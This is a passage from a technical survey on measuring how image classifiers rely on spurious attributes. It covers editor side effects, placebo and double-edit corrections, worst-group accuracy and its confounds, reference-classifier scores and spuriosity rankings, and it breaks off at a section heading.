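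Editing one attribute often changes another, probably mainly because the two are linked in the training data. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that generating counterfactual images gets harder as attributes become more strongly confounded, meaning that shared causes make them occur together. The paper measures confounding as twice the mutual information, the number of bits that one attribute reveals about the other. For two equally common classes and a background that matches the class 95% of the time, the mutual information is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, so the measure is 1.43 out of 2. The formula assumes that neither attribute causes the other. Researchers who have the editor's training data can use this measure to decide which side effects to look for first.

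Newer editors that follow text instructions also have side effects. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six of them, including Nano Banana, Qwen-Edit and Flux-Kontext-Pro, and evaluated about a million images. They gave each editor sequences of four instructions about hair, accessories or pose, applying each instruction to the result of the previous one. After each step, they compared eight features of the face, such as hair colour, beard, glasses and head position, with the same features before the step. A 35-by-35 table compares the requested changes with the changes the editors made.

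All six editors made unrequested changes, on average 25 for every 100 instructions. A common one was a new hair colour when the instruction concerned only the hairstyle. The count leaves out skin, lighting and background, so the full number of side effects is probably higher. However, the rate may be lower in a test of reliance, which usually needs only one edit, because three of the four edits in each sequence started from a picture that the editor had already altered.

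Nearly all the editors also made more unrequested changes to old faces and to the faces of dark-skinned men. The samples are small. One of the two photo collections contained only 95 pictures of 16 dark-skinned men and 41 pictures of 8 old people. If the pattern holds, though, a classifier could seem to rely on hairstyle more for one group than for another only because the editor made more unrequested changes to the first group's pictures.

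In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran 84 portraits through three openly available editors with 20 instructions each, such as turning the person into a doctor or a wheelchair user, which gave 5,040 edited portraits. None of the instructions asked for a change of skin tone, but 62% to 71% of the results, depending on the editor, had lighter skin. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. This could seriously mislead a reliance test, because an editor that lightens skin whenever it adds a hat would make the "attractive" classifier that Dash and colleagues studied, which favours pale skin, appear to favour hats.

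These percentages come from two vision-language models acting as judges. Seo and colleagues also had people rate 500 of the same images, with three raters for each. Both scales run from 1 to 5. On the skin scale, 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin.

| Editor | Edit success, model judges | Edit success, people | Skin tone, model judges | Skin tone, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
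| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Edit | 4.60 | 4.12 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

People saw lightening too, but only about a third as much as the model judges did. They also rated the edits as less successful, so a researcher who lets a model decide which edits worked would keep many that people would call failures, and the measured drop would be too small.

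Side effects can also be measured in raw pixels. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) marked the region that each of 600 editing instructions referred to and measured the average pixel change outside it. The editor FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.204. After they trained it to avoid unrequested changes, it scored 0.187, a reduction of only 8.4%. Pixel change is a crude guide to bias, however, because a slight brightness shift across the background can produce a high score without affecting the classifier, while a small change to a beak may affect it a lot.

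### Placebo edits

A placebo edit uses the same tool but leaves the value of the named attribute unchanged. For a water background, the placebo could replace one stretch of sea with another. If it damages the birds as much as the real edit does, the toy classifier's accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.88. Subtracting this loss gives the correct answer:

corrected drop = 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20

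The correction works only if the placebo does the same amount of damage as the real edit. If the placebo lowers bird recognition only to 0.88, its drop is 0.016 and the corrected figure is 0.224, which is still too high. A placebo should therefore run on the same images, redraw a region of the same size and use the same settings. Asking the editor to return the picture unchanged is a poor placebo if the editor then does very little.

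Even if the real edit and the placebo damage a picture equally, the damage may affect the label differently. Suppose the scores for bird and background add up, as Kirichenko and colleagues found they roughly do on Waterbirds. A gull contributes 3, sea adds 2, forest subtracts 2, and the classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever the total is above zero. A perfect edit from sea to forest lowers the total from 5 to 1, so the label stays right. If the editor's damage takes 1.5 off the gull's score, the total is 3.5 under the placebo, which keeps the label right, but −0.5 under the real edit, which makes it wrong. If we compared labels, we would count this gull as evidence of reliance even though a perfect edit would not have changed its label. Comparing scores avoids this problem because the total falls by 5.5 under the real edit and by 1.5 under the placebo, and the difference of 4 is exactly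 the effect of replacing sea with forest.

A placebo does not correct for failed edits. For the editor that damages every bird and replaces 75% of the backgrounds, subtracting the placebo drop from the measured drop of 0.19 leaves 0.15. Dividing this by the success rate of 0.75 gives 0.20, which is correct if the edits failed no more often on images where the classifier uses the background than on the rest.

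Editing in both directions can check for damage without a placebo. The damaging editor lowers accuracy on aligned images by 0.24. On conflicting images it raises accuracy from 0.72 to 0.88, a gain of only 0.16, because the damage offsets part of the benefit of a helpful background. Averaging the two changes gives 0.20 and cancels the damage, provided that the two edits do equal damage and the birds in the two sets are equally recognisable.

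Comparing each edited image with the generator's copy of the original, as Dash and colleagues did, partly corrects this bias. In the toy example, suppose that making the copy lowers bird recognition to 0.87 and editing lowers it to 0.85. Accuracy is then 0.896 on the copies and 0.68 on the edited images, a drop of 0.216. This drop excludes the damage from rebuilding the picture but still includes the damage from the edit itself.

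### Editing twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) develops a related correction for text. It measures how much reward models, which score the answers of language models during training, respond to properties such as length or positive sentiment. The obvious method is to ask a language model to rewrite each text, changing only the named property, and then compare the two scores. This mixed the effect of the property with the effect of cleaner text, because the language model, GPT-4o, also corrected typing errors.

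Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to the original value of the property, and to compare the two rewritten versions with each other. Both have gone through the language model, so both have lost their typing errors. For an image x with water behind the bird, the same idea would be

effect = f(edit(edit(x, land), water)) − f(edit(x, land))

where f is the classifier's output. The original photograph drops out of the formula altogether. The double edit turns out to be a placebo correction in which the placebo is the round trip from water to land and back. If the round trip lowers the toy's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.88 and the single edit lowers it to 0.68, the effect is 0.88 − 0.68 = 0.20, the same as 0.24 − 0.04.

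Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the estimate is right on average and converges on the true effect as the number of texts grows. The first is that the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the language model must be as likely to fix typing errors when it makes a text negative as when it makes it positive. The second is that the score is the sum of a part that depends on the unrequested changes and a part that depends on everything else. Otherwise, an interaction like the one that distorted the comparison of labels in the gull example could also distort this estimate.

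They tested the double rewrite on a case with a known answer. They added typing errors to film reviews that started with a vowel and measured how much the vowel affected a reward model's score, which should be hardly at all. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and it scored −5.6. A second rewrite, back to a vowel, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the expected answer of zero. Over the whole set, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as they added more typing errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

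In another test they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of text length, which should also be small. The double rewrite estimate stayed stable near zero even when they selected the reviews so that long ones tended to be positive. The single rewrite estimate also stayed near zero but drifted downwards as this link between length and sentiment grew stronger. The choice of method therefore matters most when the attribute and the unrequested changes are closely linked in the test data.

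The assumption about unrequested changes is harder to satisfy with images than with text. Once a rewrite has fixed a typing error, a second rewrite can't fix it again, but blur and distortion may build up with every edit. Nair and colleagues tracked how closely a face still resembled the same celebrity over their four-step sequences, and even the better editors lost some of the likeness. If the second edit lowers the toy's bird recognition further, from 0.85 to 0.82, the round-trip image has an accuracy of 0.856 and the estimated effect is only 0.176, so the double edit corrects too much. Comparing the classifier's accuracy after one, two and three placebo edits would show whether damage is still accumulating.

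Editing twice doesn't correct for failed edits either. If the first edit leaves the water in place, both versions show water, and the pair contributes nothing to the estimate.

### Checking the edited images

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) gives a judging model a checklist for finding unrequested changes. The model lists the changes that the instruction allows, then picks three to five features that must stay the same. It compares those features across the original and edited images and rates how well the edit preserved the object from 1 to 5.

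Other checks treat the edited region and the rest of the picture differently. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check to build training data for a judging model. Outside the region, both the pixels and the content must stay the same. Inside it, the check uses a measure chosen to ignore the requested change. For example, if the instruction is to recolour an object, the check compares only the lightness of the pixels, which shows whether the shape survived. The trained judge then decides which of two edits preserved the original better. It agreed with human experts on about 82% of comparisons, compared with about 77% for GPT-5.1 and 50% for guessing. Jiang and colleagues also found that models agree with people more often when they compare two edits than when they rate one. A reliance test usually needs a decision about a single edit, so it can't take full advantage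 of this.

General ratings can miss the unwanted changes that bias the measurement. Nair and colleagues describe an edit that changed a person's hair colour when the instruction concerned only the hairstyle. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave the edit 0.8 out of 1 on a standard rating that combines the success of the edit with the absence of unwanted changes.

Chen and colleagues have a model judge each edit by writing two lists, one of requested changes that are missing and one of changes that nobody requested. A second step merges duplicate entries, and the model checks each image again against the merged list. Two people reviewed 565 entries and agreed that 553 described something visible in the images. But when Chen and colleagues trained an editor only to shorten the list of unrequested changes, it learned to produce noise, and the judge listed almost no unrequested changes. A judge that works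 well on ordinary edits can therefore fail on unusual ones. People should check at least a random sample of the pairs, and the researcher should report the failure rate and the side effects found.

The checks must not use the output of the classifier under test. Discarding pairs because the classifier's label did not change, on the assumption that the edit failed, would remove the evidence that the classifier does not rely on the attribute.

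If a check finds a side effect on another attribute, the researcher can edit that attribute alone to estimate its contribution. Suppose adding a hat lightens the skin in 60% of images, and lightening alone flips 10% of labels. Then about 6 percentage points of the flip rate for hats could be due to skin. The researcher could instead keep only the pairs in which skin did not change, but this brings back the selection problem.

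Better instructions can also reduce side effects in advance. Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin tone, hair and facial features to the instructions for FLUX.2-dev, which made unrequested changes of race less pronounced. The reported reductions, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. The average reduction across the seven groups is 0.87, but the editor's average score was only 1.62 to begin with, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size.

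### Which other features should change

So far, any change beyond the named attribute has counted as an error. But some attributes affect others, so an edit that makes a face older should perhaps also turn the hair grey. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) studies what we can learn about such cases from photographs. It describes the world with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each feature from its causes and chance, and a final equation that turns the features into an image. A causal diagram shows which features affect which others, with an arrow from age to hair colour, for example, but does not give the equations.

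Proofs show that photographs and their labels almost never determine what an image would have looked like if one feature had been different, and that adding the correct causal diagram is still not enough, however many photographs there are.

In one of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 would have grey hair if they were young and 40 if they were old. Each photograph shows a person at only one age, so we can't tell from the data how many people belong to both groups. If everyone who is grey when young is also grey when old, 20 of the other 80 people turn grey with age. If nobody is grey at both ages, 40 of the 80 do. The probability that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5. Pan and Bareinboim construct models that match the data and the diagram equally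 well but give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.4. Without the diagram, the probability could even be zero, because something else might cause both age and grey hair in the data.

Editing an attribute can also change features that nobody has labelled. Pan and Bareinboim describe two models in which half of all people smile, whatever their age. Making a person older has no effect on the smile in one model and always reverses whether they smile in the other, yet both models produce exactly the same photographs. An editor that has learned to imitate photographs perfectly could therefore still reverse the smile whenever it ages a face, and a smile detector that looks only at the mouth would then appear to rely heavily on age.

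Since the exact answer cannot be determined, Pan and Bareinboim offer a weaker guarantee. The user names the features that matter, called the care set. An estimator is counterfactually consistent if it reproduces the observed data and changes each feature in the care set with a probability within the range that the data and the diagram allow. They prove that any generator that matches the data and follows the diagram meets this standard. In the face example, gender must stay the same because no arrow runs from age to gender, and grey hair must appear in 25% to 50% of the edits. The guarantee does not cover features outside the care set, so the background or the smile may change in any way.

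Pan and Bareinboim tested this on images of coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top, designed so that higher digits had a bar less often. When they asked for a red 3 with a bar to become a 6, the digit had to stay red and the bar had to disappear with probability at least 0.66. Their own generator stayed within this range in four repeated runs, while the three rival methods did not. One rival, CGN, handles each feature separately and kept both the colour and the bar. This fails their standard, but it is the right behaviour for measuring reliance on the digit with everything else held fixed.

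The two standards measure different effects, and the choice between them can change the result. Suppose a classifier changes its answer on 10 of every 100 young faces when the face ages but the hair keeps its colour, and on another 20 of every 100 if the hair also turns grey. Its reliance on age, as defined so far, is 0.10. If hair colour should change with age, as in the experiments by Dash and colleagues, the effect for people without grey hair is 0.10 + 0.20 × the share who turn grey. If we know only that this share is between 0.25 and 0.5, the effect could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.20. More photographs of the same kind would not narrow the range, but photographs of the same people at both ages could.

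The theorem is not an obstacle when researchers assemble the images themselves, as in Waterbirds. For an ordinary photograph of a gull at sea, they have to tell the editor whether to keep the light reflected from the water onto the bird.

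## Worst-group accuracy and what else it measures

Editing an image can damage it or change more than the named attribute, so many researchers instead compare the classifier's accuracy between groups of unedited test images. This requires only labels for the class and the attribute. But the images of gulls over water and gulls in front of a forest show different gulls, and any other difference between the two sets can also affect the comparison.

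### Definitions

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, and minority-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group with the fewest training images. The worst group is usually the smallest, but not always. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) points out that the worst group depends on the classifier, while the smallest group depends only on the data.

The toy classifier has an accuracy of 0.92 in both aligned groups and 0.72 in both conflicting groups. Its worst-group and minority-group accuracy are therefore both 0.72, and its group gap, the difference in accuracy between aligned and conflicting images, is 0.20.

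Unbiased accuracy gives every group the same weight. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, calculate it as the average of the group accuracies, which is 0.82 for the toy. Le and colleagues instead draw a balanced test set in which the attribute doesn't predict the class. They subtract the result from the accuracy on the official test set and call the difference the unbiased accuracy gap. If 95% of the official test images are aligned, the toy's gap is

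0.91 − 0.82 = (0.95 − 0.50) × 0.20 = 0.09

The same classifier would have a gap of zero if the official test set were already balanced, as the Waterbirds test set is. A gap appears on Waterbirds only if the researcher weights the groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do when they report average accuracy.

### How it became the standard score

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label. Sagawa and colleagues wanted classifiers that would still work if the mix of groups changed after training. They took up an existing idea, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst possible mix of groups. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst mix always consists of a single group. The training objective becomes

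minimise, over classifiers, the maximum over groups g of E[ loss | g ]

Worst-group accuracy is the corresponding test score. Accuracy on any mix of the same groups cannot fall below it. For example, if 95% of the test images were conflicting, the toy classifier would score 0.73, just above its worst-group accuracy of 0.72.

With standard training, the networks reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the groups combined hair colour with the label "male" or "female". Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Group DRO with a strong penalty on large network weights raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

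Many later papers use the same benchmarks and the same score. Le and colleagues call worst-group accuracy the standard metric for whether a model uses spurious correlations, and they treat a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign of reliance. Sagawa and colleagues had expected a classifier that learns the correlation to do poorly on groups where it doesn't hold, but it doesn't follow that a classifier that does poorly on a group has learned the correlation.

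Worst-group accuracy responds to the strength of the correlation. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) reports results for standard training on versions of Waterbirds that differ in how often the background matches the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 84.4% when 70% of the backgrounds matched, 71.3% at 95%, 48.7% at 99% and 30.3% at 100%. Part of the decline may come from the network getting less practice at recognising birds in unusual places, since a stronger correlation leaves fewer training images with mismatched backgrounds.

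### When conflicting images are harder

The toy so far recognises birds equally well in both sets of images. If we write c(aligned) and c(conflicting) for its accuracy on the bird in each set, the group gap becomes

gap = [ r + (1 − r) × c(aligned) ] − (1 − r) × c(conflicting)

= r + (1 − r) × [ c(aligned) − c(conflicting) ]

Only the first term measures reliance. The other measures how much harder the conflicting birds are to recognise, which is a distribution shift between the two sets of images.

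| Case | r | c(aligned) | c(conflicting) | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, conflicting | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard birds | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Conflicting birds harder | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Same birds, no reliance | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Conflicting birds easier | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |

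The gap can therefore be 10 points for a classifier that never uses the background and zero for one that uses it on a fifth of images. Perfect editing avoids this problem because it lets us compare each bird with itself on a different background. In all three cases with r = 0.20, swapping the backgrounds of the aligned images lowers accuracy by exactly 0.20.

Worst-group accuracy can also rank classifiers by reliance in the wrong order. Suppose one classifier uses the background on 20% of images and recognises every bird on the rest. It gets 80% of the conflicting images right, so its worst-group accuracy is 0.80. Another classifier never uses the background but recognises only 78% of birds, so it scores 0.78 in every group. The classifier that relies on the background therefore has the higher score. The group gap is 0.20 for the first classifier and 0 for the second, which ranks them correctly.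 But the group gap fails in other cases, and a later section proves that no score computed from labels and predictions alone can identify reliance.

### Why groups differ in difficulty

Class imbalance can lower worst-group accuracy even when a classifier does not rely on the attribute. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 24,267 blond faces among the 162,770 training images in CelebA, or 15%. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set. A classifier trained on such data tends to predict the rare class less often. Suppose a classifier looks only at hair, which is equally easy to recognise in men and women, and correctly classifies 70% of blond faces and 98% of the others. Its worst-group accuracy is 0.70, although it does not rely on the person's sex. Comparing its accuracy on blond men and blond women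 would correctly show no difference.

Idrissi and colleagues balanced the classes by sampling the rare class more often during training, without using the attribute labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.9% on CelebA and from 85.5% to 86.1% on Waterbirds, which is within the variation between training runs. Seo and Han found a much larger effect on CelebA with a smaller network. Discarding non-blond faces until the classes were equal in size raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 65.7%.

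The two results probably differ because of how the researchers chose the final network. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of images used for making such choices. With this method, even standard training reached 79.7% on CelebA, nearly twice the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the same type of network. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell by 15.6 points, averaged over four benchmarks. These are different networks, so they may also differ in how much they rely on the attribute, but worst-group accuracy alone can't show by how much.

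The decision threshold has a large effect on accuracy even when the network stays the same. Seo and Han multiplied each class's score by a constant before picking the class with the highest score. With two classes whose scores are probabilities, multiplying the score for "blond" by 4 lowers the threshold for predicting "blond" from 0.5 to 0.2. They chose the constants on a validation set with group labels, without further training. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 34.5% to 82.8%, and unbiased accuracy from 77.7% to 91.2%. They chose the constants separately for each accuracy measure, so the same constants may not achieve both improvements.

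Moving the threshold does not remove the network's dependence on the attribute. Suppose that a face's score for "blond" is the sum of a hair part and a sex part, where "female" adds 2 and "male" subtracts 2, and that the classifier predicts "blond" above zero. A blond man whose hair contributes 1.5 gets −0.5 and is misclassified. Lowering the threshold to −1 corrects this, but a brown-haired woman whose hair contributes −2.5 also gets −0.5 and is now classified as blond. The errors have only moved from blond men to brown-haired women, and changing the sex still changes the score by 4.

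Seo and Han propose robust coverage to compare classifiers regardless of threshold. They try many scaling constants, find the best worst-group accuracy available at each level of average accuracy, and calculate the area under the resulting curve. This score ranks some methods differently on CelebA. JTT gives extra weight to training images that an earlier classifier got wrong. It has a higher worst-group accuracy than standard training (75.1% against 34.5%) but a lower robust coverage (77.3 against 83.0). Group DRO beats standard training by 54 points on worst-group accuracy but by only about 4 on robust coverage. Much of these methods' apparent advantage on CelebA therefore comes from where they put the threshold.

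Another kind of threshold sets the confidence below which a classifier gives no answer. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) varied this threshold on five datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers answered fewer cases, but on CelebA worst-group accuracy fell. The network's mistakes on blond men were often confident, so removing the uncertain cases left a higher share of errors among the rest. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. Confident mistakes could result from reliance, but wrong labels would also produce them.

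CelebA contains wrong labels. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows blond people labelled as not blond, and gives this as a reason why its best worst-group accuracy was 89%. Label errors can especially distort measured accuracy in small groups. The training set has 66,874 men labelled not blond and 1,387 labelled blond. If annotators had mistakenly labelled 0.2% of the non-blond men as blond, about 134 of the 1,387 "blond men" would not be blond, and a perfect classifier would score 90% in that group.

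Label errors in the training set also affect small groups more. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a minority group of 30% to test training methods designed to tolerate such errors. It measured calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration for the majority group held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but even low rates of label error affected it for the minority group.

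Networks also generalise less well to groups with few training images. For a network trained with group DRO on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured a difference between training and test accuracy of 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. A standard network that correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group still had a test accuracy of 60.0% in its worst group. The lowest measured accuracy among several small groups also tends to be too low by chance, which the section on sample size covers.

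The objects may also differ between groups. In ordinary photographs, gulls over the open sea may be farther from the camera than gulls on land, which makes them smaller in the image and harder to identify. Sagawa and colleagues could limit such differences in the Waterbirds test set because they chose the background for each bird, but nobody can do this for the faces in CelebA.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tried to separate the difficulty that comes from a spurious correlation from all other difficulty. They train one network normally and another with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size, which makes the correlation less useful. Their statistic K compares how well the two networks predict the labels of the worst test group:

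K = log [ P(labels | weighted network) / P(labels | normal network) ]

A high K means that the weighted network does much better on the worst group, so the correlation probably caused much of the difficulty. As expected, strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA raised K, and replacing the backgrounds with grey lowered it. Adding noise to the birds also raised K, probably because the background becomes more useful when the bird is harder to see. So, unlike in the toy, reliance and difficulty are not independent.

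| Benchmark | Spread of group accuracies under standard training (standard deviation, points) | K | Worst-group accuracy of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.6 | 2.39 | 87.8% |
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 1.32 | 87.0% |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.5 | 0.22 | 91.8% |
| NICO++ | 11.1 | −0.47 | 37.8% |

Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, have a similar spread between groups. But on NICO++ the weighted network was less accurate on the worst group than the normal network, and no method got above 37.8%. This suggests that most of the difficulty of NICO++ doesn't come from a spurious correlation. K could also be low because weighting fails to reduce reliance, for example when the small groups contain too few images to learn from.

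Bell and colleagues built a check called Animals vs. Plants, whose four groups combine animal or plant with Asia or Europe. A simple classifier given the network's pretrained features identified the continent no better than chance, so a network can hardly rely on the continent. Accuracy still varied between the groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

Benchmarks rank training methods differently, as we would expect if they contain different kinds of difficulty. In published results for 22 methods, Kirichenko and colleagues' method of retraining only the last layer on balanced data ranked first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

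### Dividing by a reference classifier

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, correct for difficulty by comparing the classifier with one that doesn't use the attribute. They work with text, but the method carries over to images. Their spuriousness score is

score = | 1 − Acc / Acc* |

where Acc is the tested classifier's accuracy on the conflicting images and Acc* is the reference classifier's accuracy on the same images. For the toy with harder conflicting birds, Acc is 0.64. If the reference recognises those birds with accuracy 0.80, the score is 1 − 0.64/0.80 = 0.20, which is r. The difficulty cancels because it lowers both accuracies by the same factor.

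Kumar and colleagues build the reference by training on a subset of the data in which the attribute has only one value and so can't predict the class. They checked the score on an artificial task of detecting whether a sentence contains a number word, using data in which sentences with number words were usually longer. They also changed the length directly and measured how much the classifier's probability changed. The score and this change had a correlation of 0.83. This supports the score in a case where a researcher can intervene cleanly, but it is weak evidence about how the score performs on photographs.

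A reference that is too weak can hide reliance or exaggerate it. Suppose the reference recognises the conflicting birds with accuracy 0.70 because it had less training data. The score is then 1 − 0.64/0.70 = 0.09, less than half the true reliance. With a reference at 0.50, the ratio is 1.28, and the absolute value turns −0.28 into a score of 0.28. Reporting the score without the absolute value would help, since a negative result would show that the reference is too weak.

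The reference can easily be weak. The Waterbirds training set, for example, has only 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds and 184 landbirds on water backgrounds, so a reference trained on only one background has few examples of one class. Half of its test groups also have a background absent from its training data, which may lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to the birds.

Sometimes no subset of the data is suitable for training a reference. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so each background appears with only one class, and a classifier can't learn the task from images with a single background. ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, is less extreme. In the version that Le and colleagues used, no malignant lesion has a coloured patch next to it, but the pictures without patches include both classes, so a reference can train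 on those.

Age and lighting are hard to hold at a single value, since every face has some age and every photograph some lighting. Researchers who can only send images to a company's model can't retrain it on a subset. They could train a smaller model as the reference, but its accuracy would differ from the company model's for many reasons besides the attribute. Even a reference trained on a subset may rely on the attribute if it starts from a network pretrained on other pictures, where the same correlation may hold.

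Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds network on balanced data. The retrained network is a possible substitute for the reference because it extracts the same features from each picture as the original. Its accuracy on the weakest group is 92.9%, compared with 74.9% for the original, which gives 1 − 74.9/92.9 = 0.19. This estimate is rough because the retraining reduces the network's use of the background but may not eliminate it.

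### Attributes taken from captions

All of these scores need attribute labels. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, obtain them automatically. A vision-language model describes each training image in words, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives, such as "water" or "tree branch". Each word becomes an attribute that an image has if its description contains the word. For a class and an attribute, the spuriousness score is

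score = tanh | log( accuracy with the attribute / accuracy without it ) |

where both accuracies cover images of that class only. The function tanh compresses the result to a range from 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, the toy's waterbirds score tanh(log(0.92/0.72)) = 0.24 when the birds are equally hard. With harder conflicting birds, the score is 0.35, and a classifier with no reliance still scores 0.12. Working within one class removes the effect of class imbalance, but the score confuses difficulty with reliance just as the group gap does.

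The absolute value also removes the direction, so an attribute that lowers accuracy counts as much as one that raises it. Zheng and colleagues chose this because they use the score to find weaknesses and then retrain the classifier to reduce them.

The score is zero if none of the images of the class have the attribute, or if all of them do, since an attribute present in every image may be part of the object itself, like a bird's beak. This rule fails if the correlation is perfect. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, "water" scores zero, even though a classifier could be relying on it alone.

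Researchers who want to measure reliance should compute the score on held-out images rather than training images. The standard networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified nearly every training image correctly in all groups, so both accuracies would be close to 1 and the score close to zero, even though the networks did poorly on the worst test group.

Missing words in the captions can also hide reliance. Suppose the toy classifier is 0.92 accurate on 1,057 waterbirds over water and 0.72 accurate on 56 waterbirds on land, and the captions fail to mention the water in a random fifth of the water images. About 211 images then move to the "without water" set, where they outnumber the 56 that belong there and raise the set's accuracy to 0.88. The score falls from 0.24 to about 0.05. Checking the images in that set by hand would correct most of this error, and the set is small enough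 to check.

### Harm to a group

A low worst-group accuracy means that the classifier makes many mistakes on some group of images, whatever the cause, and sometimes that is what a user needs to know. Jones and colleagues describe networks that detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube. The patients with fluid but no tube are the most important to find, because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet. A hospital that uses such a network needs to know how many of these patients the network misses, regardless of whether it relied on tubes or their fluid was harder to see.

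The right fix for low worst-group accuracy depends on its cause. Changing the threshold may help if the classifier predicts the rare class too seldom, and new labels will help if the old ones are wrong. Methods that reduce reliance on an attribute should help only if the classifier relies on it. Bell and colleagues make this point about Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by region. Its K is low, so they question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to make image classifiers work better outside Western countries. Three such methods, each chosen by a different rule, reached worst-group accuracies between 58.7% and 59.3% on Dollar Street.

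## Ranking images by how strongly a cue is present

In ordinary photographs, an attribute is often present to some degree, whereas comparing groups treats it as either present or absent. For example, the water behind a gull may be open sea, a strip of harbour or a puddle. A ranking method scores each image of a class for how strongly the cue is present, sorts the images by score, and compares the classifier's accuracy at the two ends. The score measures spuriosity, which is how strongly an image contains cues that accompany a class without defining it. The spurious gap is accuracy on the images with the highest spuriosity minus accuracy on those with the lowest.

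### From a network's features to a ranking

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022, revised 2023). ImageNet has more than a million pictures, too many to label by hand for how much of each cue they contain, so they used the features of a separate network instead. These features are the numbers the network computes just before its last layer, and each tends to respond to some visual pattern.

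Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, chose an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on pictures with small disturbances designed to cause mistakes. They explain that such networks are easier to interpret because altering a picture to raise one of the network's features makes recognisable objects appear in it. The same procedure with an ordinary network produces meaningless noise.

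For each class, the method multiplies each feature by its last-layer weight for that class, averages the products over the training images the network assigns to the class, and keeps the five features with the highest averages. People then look at the images that activate each feature most, with heat maps showing where the activation arises, and mark the feature as core or spurious. For hummingbirds, a feature that responds to the beak would be core, and one that responds to a bird feeder would be spurious.

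If a class has m spurious features, the spuriosity of an image x is

spuriosity(x) = (1/m) × Σ [ (aᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ ]

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i in the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the images of the class. Suppose the feeder feature has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a flower feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An image with activations of 2.0 and 0.1 is two standard deviations above average for feeders and one below for flowers, so its spuriosity is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Without the division by σ, the feeder feature would dominate the score simply because its numbers are larger.

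The average mixes cues, so an image with a prominent feeder and no flowers can rank below one with a little of both. To measure reliance on one named attribute, we should keep only the feature that matches it, if the network has one.

### What the ImageNet study found

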